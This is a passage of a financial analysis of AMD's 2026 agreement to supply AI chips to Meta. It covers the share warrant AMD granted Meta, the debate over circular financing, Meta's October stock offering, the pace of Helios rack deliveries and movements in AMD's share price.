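When a supplier invests first, the customer can use the money to place its order. Meta cannot pay for chips with an unvested warrant, and the terms do not allow Meta to sell the unvested part to raise money. Meta therefore needs another source of cash for at least the first gigawatt.

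AMD also takes less risk than a supplier that invests in its customer first. If Meta bought $10 billion of chips and then stopped, AMD would keep the $10 billion, whatever later happened to Meta. It might have issued valuable shares in return, but it would not be waiting for Meta to repay a loan.

### How Meta could recover part of its spending

Once Meta has earned shares, it can sell them on the stock market and use the money to buy more chips. If a tranche contained 10 million shares, an invented number, Meta could sell them for about $4.7 billion at AMD's 2 November price of $466.84. If a gigawatt of chips cost $15 billion, that would pay for nearly a third of the next gigawatt.

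AMD's revenue from the next gigawatt would then come partly from the sale of AMD's own shares. The cash would come from the investors who bought those shares, not from AMD, and AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost through dilution.

The deal can create a feedback loop. A large order from Meta may raise AMD's share price, which helps Meta earn shares and makes them more valuable. Meta then has more reason to buy another gigawatt, and the new order may raise the share price again.

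The loop also works in reverse, because a lower share price would give Meta less reason to buy from AMD when AMD most needed orders. If AMD's shares fell to $200, the same 10 million shares would pay for only about 13% of a $15 billion gigawatt, and further tranches might not vest at all.

People who call the deal circular emphasise this connection between AMD's equity and its sales. Others, including Shan and colleagues, regard the shares as a rebate, the word used in the contract's tax clause. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) similarly argued in *Meta, Adding It Up* that AI suppliers' invoices show only part of what customers pay for computing, because suppliers adjust the price with shares, warrants, guarantees and loans.

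The warrant is better described as a rebate to Meta than as financing. A shop that refunds part of the price after a purchase is not financing its customer, even if the customer spends the refund there. But the objection about misleading sales figures still has some force, because an investor might compare AMD's revenue with that of a competitor that gives no rebate.

AMD's accounts address only part of this problem, because AMD should deduct only the warrant's original value from revenue. If that value was $150 for each of the 10 million shares, also an invented figure, AMD would report $13.5 billion of revenue from a $15 billion gigawatt. If Meta then sold the shares at $466.84, its net spending would be only $10.3 billion. Some of that difference is Meta's gain from holding AMD shares while they rose, so it should not all be counted as overstated revenue.

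The warrant also makes it harder to judge independent demand for AMD's chips. Meta clearly wants AI chips, but nobody outside the two companies knows how many gigawatts it would have ordered from AMD at the same invoice price without the shares. It would probably have ordered some, since it was buying AMD's GPUs before it had a warrant, but possibly far less than six gigawatts.

### Meta's share sale in October 2026

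Until October, AMD had promised Meta shares but no cash. That changed when Meta launched stock offerings of about $35 billion on 26 October to finance its AI expansion (Reuters, *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion*, 2026). Meta announced that it planned to sell $22.5 billion of ordinary Class A shares and 250 million depositary shares, each representing a twentieth of a preferred share that will later convert into ordinary shares.

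Meta then increased the ordinary share offering to $25 billion, pricing 40 million shares at $625 each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). The depositary shares cost $50 each and were to raise about $12.5 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Meta普通股发行规模上调至250亿美元，此前为225亿美元* (2026).

| Part of the plan | Size | When Meta receives the cash |
|---|---|---|
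| Class A shares | 40 million at $625, or $25 billion | By 19 November 2027 |
| Depositary shares | 250 million at $50, or $12.5 billion | When the sale closes |
| Further share sales | Up to $60 billion | As Meta sells them |

The long delay for the Class A shares comes from a forward sale. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs arrange for investors to receive shares immediately, borrowing existing ones if necessary. Meta issues new shares to the banks later and expects to receive about $24.9 billion then, before expenses.

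Meta intends to raise the remaining money in stages. MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026) put the whole plan at $95 billion and reported that it would continue into early 2027. The larger Class A sale increased the maximum to $97.5 billion.

Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) also describes a new non-voting Class C stock, to be created in January 2027, that the company could use to raise capital and pay employees. Holding companies linked to Mark Zuckerberg, with 56.1% of the votes, had already approved it. Selling these shares would let Meta raise more money without weakening their control, so October's sale may not be the last.

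Meta's filing listed up to $5 billion of non-binding interest in the first sale from three of its chip suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Discloses About $35 Billion in Offerings* (2026). The filing did not divide the total among them. The next day, AMD pledged $1 billion and Nvidia $3 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*, inferred that Broadcom would invest the remaining $1 billion.

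Cape Fear Advisors noted that the suppliers were to buy at the same price and on the same terms as other investors. 杨 reports in *Meta 250亿美元股票发行获5倍超额认购* that the $625 price was 2.7% below the close on the Friday before the offering launched, and that Meta's shares fell to $620 on the Tuesday after the launch, which left buyers at $625 with a slight loss. AMD neither gave Meta a discount nor received a bargain through this purchase, whereas the February warrant was a large concession.

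### How much difference does AMD's $1 billion make?

AMD explained the investment as support for a partnership. Lilly reported that Lisa Su called Meta "a strategic partner" and mentioned years of technical collaboration on EPYC processors, Instinct GPUs and open software. Su said that with Helios running at Meta, the companies were taking the partnership to "a new scale". This explanation suggests that AMD bought Meta's shares mainly because Meta is a customer, rather than because it thought they were cheap at $625. Critics of circular financing object to this kind of motive.

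The money is harder to see as payment for an order, because Meta had committed to the first gigawatt eight months earlier and neither company described the investment as a condition of buying more.

Nvidia's $3 billion investment is closer to the pattern critics describe. Deutscher reported that it was part of an expanded partnership in which Meta plans to use more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, Vera CPUs and networking equipment. Nvidia will also help Meta make its Muse models faster and cheaper to run. The investment and the plans for more purchases came at the same time, though Nvidia has not said that either depends on the other.

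AMD's investment is small by any relevant measure:

| AMD's $1 billion compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's first share sale | $37.5 billion | 2.7% |
| Meta's forecast capital spending for 2026 | $135–145 billion | about 0.7% |
| AMD's minimum expected revenue from the first gigawatt | $10 billion | 10% |
| The lower estimate for all 6 gigawatts | $60 billion | 1.7% |
| The higher estimate for all 6 gigawatts | $100 billion | 1% |

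At the rate Meta spent in the third quarter, $1 billion would cover its capital spending for less than three days. Even if Meta used all of it to buy AMD's chips, it would need at least $9 billion more for the first gigawatt. AMD pledged the money to the "equity offering", which could mean either kind of share. If AMD bought Class A shares, Meta might not receive the cash until late 2027 because of the forward sale.

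Meta could almost certainly have sold the shares to someone else. Investors ordered about five times as many Class A shares as Meta was selling, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina. That is roughly $125 billion of orders for $25 billion of stock. 杨 added that demand for the depositary shares was also several times the amount on sale, and that more than half of the Class A shares went to long-term investors and existing shareholders.

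Those orders exaggerate demand somewhat, because investors often ask for more shares than they expect to get. The suppliers' interest may also have encouraged other buyers. Baker described this effect at Anthropic, where investments from Amazon and Alphabet signaled confidence and made others more willing to invest. But Anthropic was a young private company when Amazon first invested. Meta has published its accounts for years, which gave investors much better information than a supplier's pledge could.

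AMD's investment in Meta therefore strengthens the criticism in principle more than in practice. Since October, AMD's defenders can no longer reply that it gave Meta no cash. AMD has also pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so its purchase of Meta shares was not an exception. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom together pledged about 13% of the first $37.5 billion of Meta shares, which is noticeable but far from enough to make Meta dependent on them. It would be more worrying if suppliers bought much of the next $60 billion.

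### Who would lose if AI disappoints?

One way to judge a circular deal is to ask who loses money if AI earns less than expected. Meta would bear most of the loss on chips it had already bought. It would own expensive hardware that brought in too little revenue, and AMD has disclosed no term that would let Meta return the chips for a refund. Meta's shareholders and lenders would share the loss.

AMD could lose all its orders beyond the first gigawatt and might be left with unused manufacturing capacity it had reserved for them. Its direct investment in Meta is a much smaller risk. If Meta's shares fell by half, AMD would lose $500 million on its $1 billion stake, about a fifth of its net income in the third quarter of 2026.

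In a slump, any supplier loses orders, but a supplier in a circular deal also loses the money it invested in its customers. AMD mainly risks losing orders from Meta, whereas a supplier that had invested tens of billions of dollars in an unprofitable customer could lose large amounts in both sales and investment.

The warrant could still spread losses in other ways. If Meta kept the AMD shares it earned, they would probably fall in value while its own AI business was struggling. If Meta had sold them, the buyers would take that loss instead. AMD's existing shareholders would still be diluted.

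### Could Meta pay without its suppliers?

Meta could plainly pay for the chips when it signed the agreement. In the third quarter of 2025, its revenue exceeded its costs by $20.5 billion, slightly more than its $19.4 billion of capital spending, according to Meta. It also returned $4.5 billion to shareholders through dividends and stock buybacks.

A year later, Meta was selling stock to pay for its expansion, and its free cash flow had turned negative. Lenders had also become somewhat more cautious. Orders for Meta's $25 billion bond sale in April 2026 peaked at $96 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Orders for a $30 billion sale six months earlier had reached about $125 billion. On nearly every part of the April sale, investors also received a higher risk premium, the extra interest they demand for lending to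 a company instead of the US government.

Meta has therefore become more dependent on outside investors, but not on AMD. Orders for its bonds suggest it could still borrow four times as much as it needed, and it could slow its building programme before it needed help from its suppliers.

The same test is less reassuring when applied to other AI companies. The table shows the results for four arrangements and the likely loss for each supplier.

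| Arrangement | What the supplier provides | Could the customer pay without it? | Supplier's main loss if AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's warrant for Meta | Up to 160 million shares, after purchases | Yes | Future orders |
| AMD's and Nvidia's pledges to Meta | $4 billion for Meta shares | Yes | Future orders and some of the $4 billion |
| Nvidia's 2025 agreement with OpenAI | Up to $100 billion of investment | Probably not on the same scale | Future orders and much of what it had invested |
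| Amazon's investments in Anthropic | $13 billion from 2023 to 2026, by Baker's figures | Uncertain | Future orders and some of its stake |

Baker saw nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising start-up that is also its customer. The concern was that Amazon and Alphabet provide, directly or indirectly, a substantial part of the money Anthropic spends on computing from them. AMD does not provide a comparable share of Meta's budget.

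### Does Meta use the chips?

A company that bought chips mainly to earn shares might leave them in storage or install them slowly. Meta already uses the GPUs it bought earlier to rank and recommend posts, which suggests that its demand for them was genuine. That work supports its advertising business, so Meta can earn revenue from these chips without relying on people to pay for AI.

There is less evidence for the new chips. Meta has not published how many hours a day its AMD GPUs are in use or how much revenue they help earn. SemiAnalysis also reported that Meta's group for advanced language models has no interest in the custom system. If Meta's other teams need fewer chips than Meta ordered, some could sit idle even if the company bought them in good faith.

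The warrant may discourage Meta from buying chips it would not use. ABI Research expected the warrant's secret technical conditions to cover system integration and especially the performance of AMD's ROCm software. If so, Meta would have to get the chips working before it could receive the shares. ABI Research urged AMD to publish at least some of the conditions to reassure future customers. Publishing them would also help investors judge whether AMD is rewarding Meta for using the chips or only for buying them.

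## How far have deliveries and AMD's share price come?

AMD's shares passed $600, the warrant's highest price threshold, less than seven months after the agreement. Deliveries have been much slower. In late October 2026, Meta was still testing its first Helios racks, and a gigawatt requires thousands of racks. By early December, neither company had announced that any tranche of the warrant had vested.

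### From validation to the first racks

On its February conference call, AMD said the MI450 chips and the Helios rack were in validation, the stage when engineers run real programs on early hardware to find faults before mass production. AMD planned to send samples to customers soon. It expected to begin production shipments of both the standard GPU and Meta's custom version in the second half of 2026.

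"Helios is in full production", Lisa Su said in a speech in San Francisco on 23 July, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). Shipments were to start at the end of the third quarter and increase into 2027, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), which also reported that demand for the MI450 series was above AMD's expectations. Meta's engineers had already begun testing their workloads on Helios racks, according to AMD's press release for the launch, *AAI 2026* (2026).

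On 3 November, Su told analysts that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" in the third quarter. That quarter ended on 26 September, so if AMD kept to its July schedule, the quarter's results include at most the first few weeks of shipments. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, quoted Su as saying that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle "brought their first Helios racks online quickly".

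A week earlier, on 27 October, AMD had described Meta's progress more cautiously, saying that Meta had installed its first Helios systems and was testing them. AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future" but gave no date or number of systems, as EconoTimes' *AMD Says Meta Is Testing Helios Systems* (2026) pointed out. The two accounts are compatible, because a rack can be online and running Meta's models while engineers are still testing it. But they don't show that Meta was using Helios to serve its apps.

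| Date in 2026 | Stage of Helios and the MI450 series | Position at Meta |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Hardware and software validation | Contract just signed |
| 23 July | Full production | Early access, testing under way |
| Third quarter | First volume shipments of the MI455X | One of five lead customers with racks |
| 27 October | Shipments increasing | First systems installed and under test |
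| Fourth quarter | AMD expects a large increase in deployments | No public schedule |

### Which GPU do Meta's first racks contain?

Meta's first racks probably contain the standard MI455X, not the custom GPU. Su mentioned the racks immediately after announcing volume shipments of the MI455X, and AMD has not announced any shipments of the custom chip. In July, AMD wrote that Meta "plans to deploy" the custom GPU. In its October statement, AMD still described that deployment as in the future, according to *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026).

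This is not certain, because AMD has not said what is in Meta's racks. They could include a few custom GPUs for testing, even though AMD wrote about the main deployment in the future tense. But starting with standard racks would make sense. The two chips share an architecture, so Meta's engineers can test most of their software on the standard one, and AMD was already making that chip for other customers.

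The answer could affect the warrant, but AMD has blacked out the list of products that count towards Meta's shares. If the list for the first tranche contains only the custom GPU that AMD announced in February for the first gigawatt, Meta's progress towards that tranche could still be zero. If the list includes the standard chip, the racks Meta has bought should count, though AMD may have only lent it some racks for testing.

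AMD began volume shipments of the standard GPU on schedule, so any prediction that Helios would miss 2026 altogether was wrong. Reports that large deliveries would slip into 2027 may still prove right. AMD planned for shipments to keep increasing in 2027, and by early December it had not confirmed that the custom GPU had met its second-half 2026 target.

### What AMD's results show

AMD's revenue reached a record $13.4 billion in the three months to 26 September, up 45% from a year earlier. In August, AMD had forecast roughly $13 billion. Data centre revenue rose 97% to $8.5 billion.

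| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 10.3 | 11.5 | 13.4 | about 17 |
| Data centre revenue | 5.8 | 6.7 | 8.5 | not given |

These results show little about Meta directly, because AMD does not publish revenue by customer and its data centre revenue combines GPUs with EPYC CPUs, which Meta also buys in large numbers. Su said that server CPU sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled, so Helios cannot account for all the growth.

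The results give a rough limit on shipments. Data centre revenue was $1.8 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second. If all of the increase came from standard Helios racks at the reported $5 million to $5.5 million each, AMD shipped about 330 to 360 racks. At 245 kilowatts each, they would draw 80 to 90 megawatts. AMD may receive much less than the full price of a rack, since other companies supply some parts and assemble some of the systems. If it received half, the same revenue would represent up to 180 megawatts.

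That total covers all five lead customers. If each received an equal share, Meta would have had between 16 and 36 megawatts by late September, or roughly 2% to 4% of its first gigawatt. Helios sales could have been larger than the increase in revenue if sales of older GPUs fell. But CPUs probably accounted for much of the increase, which would make the true figure smaller. This is only an estimate, because neither company has published the amount shipped.

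AMD forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%, which is 27% above the third quarter. It also expects deliveries to increase as Lenovo, HPE, Dell and Supermicro begin shipping Helios systems. According to Eastmoney, AMD expects its data centre AI revenue to exceed its server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter.

Even so, Meta is very unlikely to have its full gigawatt by the end of the year. If AMD's other businesses bring in as much as they did in the third quarter, about $12.2 billion of the forecast would come from data centres. If $7 billion of that came from AI products, all sold as standard Helios racks, AMD would ship 1,400 racks to all its customers at $5 million each, or 2,800 at half that price. A gigawatt takes at least about 2,600 standard racks, so even at the lower price Meta would need almost all of them, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle are also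 waiting for racks.

### The outlook for 2027

AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027. Its revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 and its fourth-quarter forecast add up to about $52 billion, so growth of that size would bring 2027 revenue to at least $94 billion. AMD expects more than 80% of the 2027 total, or at least $75 billion, to come from data centres. Server CPU revenue should double, and AI revenue should grow even faster.

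According to Kovar, an analyst on the November call asked Su about roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD systems that customers planned to deploy in 2027. That would be enough to complete the first gigawatt for each of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, but would leave almost nothing for Microsoft, Oracle and smaller customers. AMD has not published how it will divide the supply.

Meta and OpenAI would together need about 2.7 gigawatts a year to complete their orders before their warrants expire. If AMD supplied three gigawatts in 2027 and Anthropic took one, at most two would be left for Meta and OpenAI. They could still finish on time, but AMD would have to supply them faster in later years. Meta's optional purchases therefore depend on AMD's capacity as well as on how much Meta wants to buy.

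The outlook also provides a rough check on the value of a gigawatt. AMD's data centre revenue should total about $33 billion in 2026. If CPUs bring in half of that, doubling CPU revenue would take it to $33 billion in 2027, leaving about $42 billion for AI. Over 3 gigawatts, that is $14 billion per gigawatt, near the lower end of the $12 billion to $22 billion estimated from rack prices. However, AMD's forecast is a minimum, and what customers deploy in a year may not match what they buy that year.

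In August, AMD expected server CPU revenue to grow by more than 70% in 2027, and by November it expected CPU revenue to double. Su said the forecast rose because customers had expanded their plans and AMD had secured more supply. She did not mention any change in Meta's order, so the higher forecast is not evidence that Meta has committed to a second gigawatt.

### What could hold up the first gigawatt

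AMD needs enough chips and other components, and Meta needs somewhere to use them. On the November call, AMD acknowledged that demand exceeded supply. According to Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, Su met TSMC and other suppliers in Taiwan in October and said AMD had secured the parts it needed to grow. AMD's inventory rose to $11.5 billion as it prepared for data centre orders. That suggests it was holding a lot of parts and unfinished systems, but a rack cannot ship if even one important part is missing.

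**Memory.** At 12 stacks of high-bandwidth memory per GPU, a gigawatt of complete standard racks would need about 3.5 million stacks. The custom GPU could reduce that number. If each GPU has six stacks and each rack uses 155 kilowatts, a gigawatt of racks would hold about 465,000 GPUs but need only 2.8 million stacks. Each stack would also hold less, so Meta's gigawatt would need about half as much total memory. AMD would still have to compete for memory supplies, and Eastmoney reported that rising memory costs were putting pressure on AMD's profits.

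After TSMC makes the dies, they go through advanced packaging. A packaging plant joins them to the memory through very dense wiring, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the computer. A fault at this stage can waste many good dies and memory stacks at once. Nvidia's GPUs need similar packaging, so AMD cannot solve a packaging shortage just by ordering more dies.

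Meta has to finish data centres with enough electricity and liquid cooling for the racks. In October it was building four clusters of more than a gigawatt each, and it planned to nearly double its total capacity during 2026, according to *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试* (孙, 2026). Meta therefore has plenty of space under construction, but that space also has to hold Nvidia's systems and Meta's own chips.

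Su was confident about this part of the schedule. She told analysts that AMD had planned the increase with its customers and knew which data centres its GPUs would go to. She was speaking about all AMD's customers, and gave no dates for Meta's sites. A late building would not necessarily delay the first tranche, which vests on shipment. But Meta would have little reason to accept thousands of racks it could not switch on, and it might need working systems to meet the warrant's secret exercise conditions.

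### The market's first reaction

AMD's shares closed at $197.42 before the announcement. Chapman reported that they rose more than 9% in premarket trading on 24 February. A 9% rise took the price to about $215 and added about $29 billion to AMD's market value.

Investors already knew about the warrant, so the higher price accounted for dilution. They apparently expected AMD to gain more from the order than it gave away, unlike Vivek Arya, who called the deal an "even swap". But premarket trading is usually light, and a first reaction is weak evidence of what a five-year contract is worth.

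Analysts were less enthusiastic than the share price suggested. Several of their questions on the day were about the cost of the warrant and how firm Meta's order was. The following week, Valle (2026), in *AMD and Meta’s Deal is One of the Most Significant AI Infrastructure*, questioned whether the deal would deliver.

### From $197 to $649, and back below $500

AMD's shares rose quickly during the spring and summer. On 5 May, AMD (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $10.3 billion. The shares reached a record of about $558 during the day on 15 June, according to *AMD Jumps 8% to a Record High, NVIDIA Climbs 4%* (Moadel, 2026). The shares fell more than 9% after the second-quarter report in August, even though data centre revenue had more than doubled.

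The shares recovered and passed $600 in September. AMD's market value first exceeded $1 trillion on 21 September, according to Milwaukee Sun's *AMD joins $1 trillion club as shares surge to record high*. With about 1.63 billion shares, that requires a price of roughly $613. *AMD-Aktie mit +10%* (2026), a German market report, gives a price of about $621.50 after trading closed. The shares reached another record, $633.91, on 2 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AMD Clears $633 as the Stock Nears a Trillion-Dollar Market Cap* (2026).

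The highest close was $649.42, on 6 October, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles 8% For A Second Straight Day* (2026). That was 8% above the warrant's last threshold and 3.3 times the price before the Meta announcement.

By 2 November, the day before the third-quarter report, AMD's shares had fallen to $466.84. After the report, they rose more than 5% in late trading, according to Wheatley; *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026) reported a rise of about 8%. Chip stocks then had their worst sell-off since 2020. *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound* (Moadel, 2026) reported that AMD was up 8% again before the market opened on 6 November.

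AMD's share price came close to $600 again in mid-November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026) reported a close of $535.83 after a one-day fall of 8.4%, which implies a previous close of about $585. The shares fell almost another 8% on 19 November, cutting AMD's market value by about $67 billion. Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*, named several causes, including a short seller's report about China and investors selling other shares to buy Anthropic's.

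| Date in 2026 | AMD share price | Percentage of $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | $197.42 (close) | 33% |
| 15 June | about $558 (during the day) | 93% |
| 6 October | $649.42 (close) | 108% |
| 2 November | $466.84 (close) | 78% |
| Mid-November | $535.83 (close) | 89% |
| 24 November | $413.27 (close) | 69% |
| 25 November | $379.38 (morning) | 63% |
| 4 December | $448.31 (morning) | 75% |

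Most of the autumn drop in AMD's share price had little to do with Meta's order. On 24 November, shares in 30 of the 32 other large chip companies that International Business Times counted also fell. The US government had just blacklisted an Nvidia customer and a Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba, barring both from buying advanced AI chips. AMD published no results or regulatory filings that day.

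The fall on 4 December had more to do with AMD's customers. AMD was down nearly 8% after a report that OpenAI was behind its fourth-quarter revenue target, according to International Business Times' *AMD Stock Tumbles Nearly 8% as Report on OpenAI Revenue Shortfall* (2026). Investors worried that OpenAI would spend less on computing. Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron each also fell nearly 8% that morning, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026).

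Problems at OpenAI could therefore affect Meta's warrant. If OpenAI cut its orders and AMD's shares fell, the share price could miss one of the warrant's thresholds even if Meta bought every gigawatt on time.

### Has any tranche vested?

The estimates from AMD's revenue make it very unlikely that, by early December, AMD had shipped Meta the full gigawatt that the first tranche requires. AMD has to revalue its customer warrants even before they vest, so its third-quarter loss on them does not show that Meta had earned any shares.

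The price conditions may be much closer to being met. If a single close above each threshold is enough, AMD's shares met all of them in the autumn. They may also have met a test based on the average price over a short period. But if the price has to be above the threshold when Meta completes a purchase, the October record may not count. The shares would have to rise 34% from $448.31 to reach $600.

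Past falls suggest that a recovery could take a long time. Since 1980, AMD's shares had fallen at least 35% from a record high six times before, according to International Business Times. Each time, they then fell a further 41% to 95% before bottoming out. This time, a 35% drop put the price at about $422, so even the smallest of those further falls would take it to about $249. Six cases are too few for a forecast, and AMD's business is now much larger and more profitable. Meta has until February 2031 to meet the remaining conditions, so it can wait for the price to recover while AMD builds the racks.
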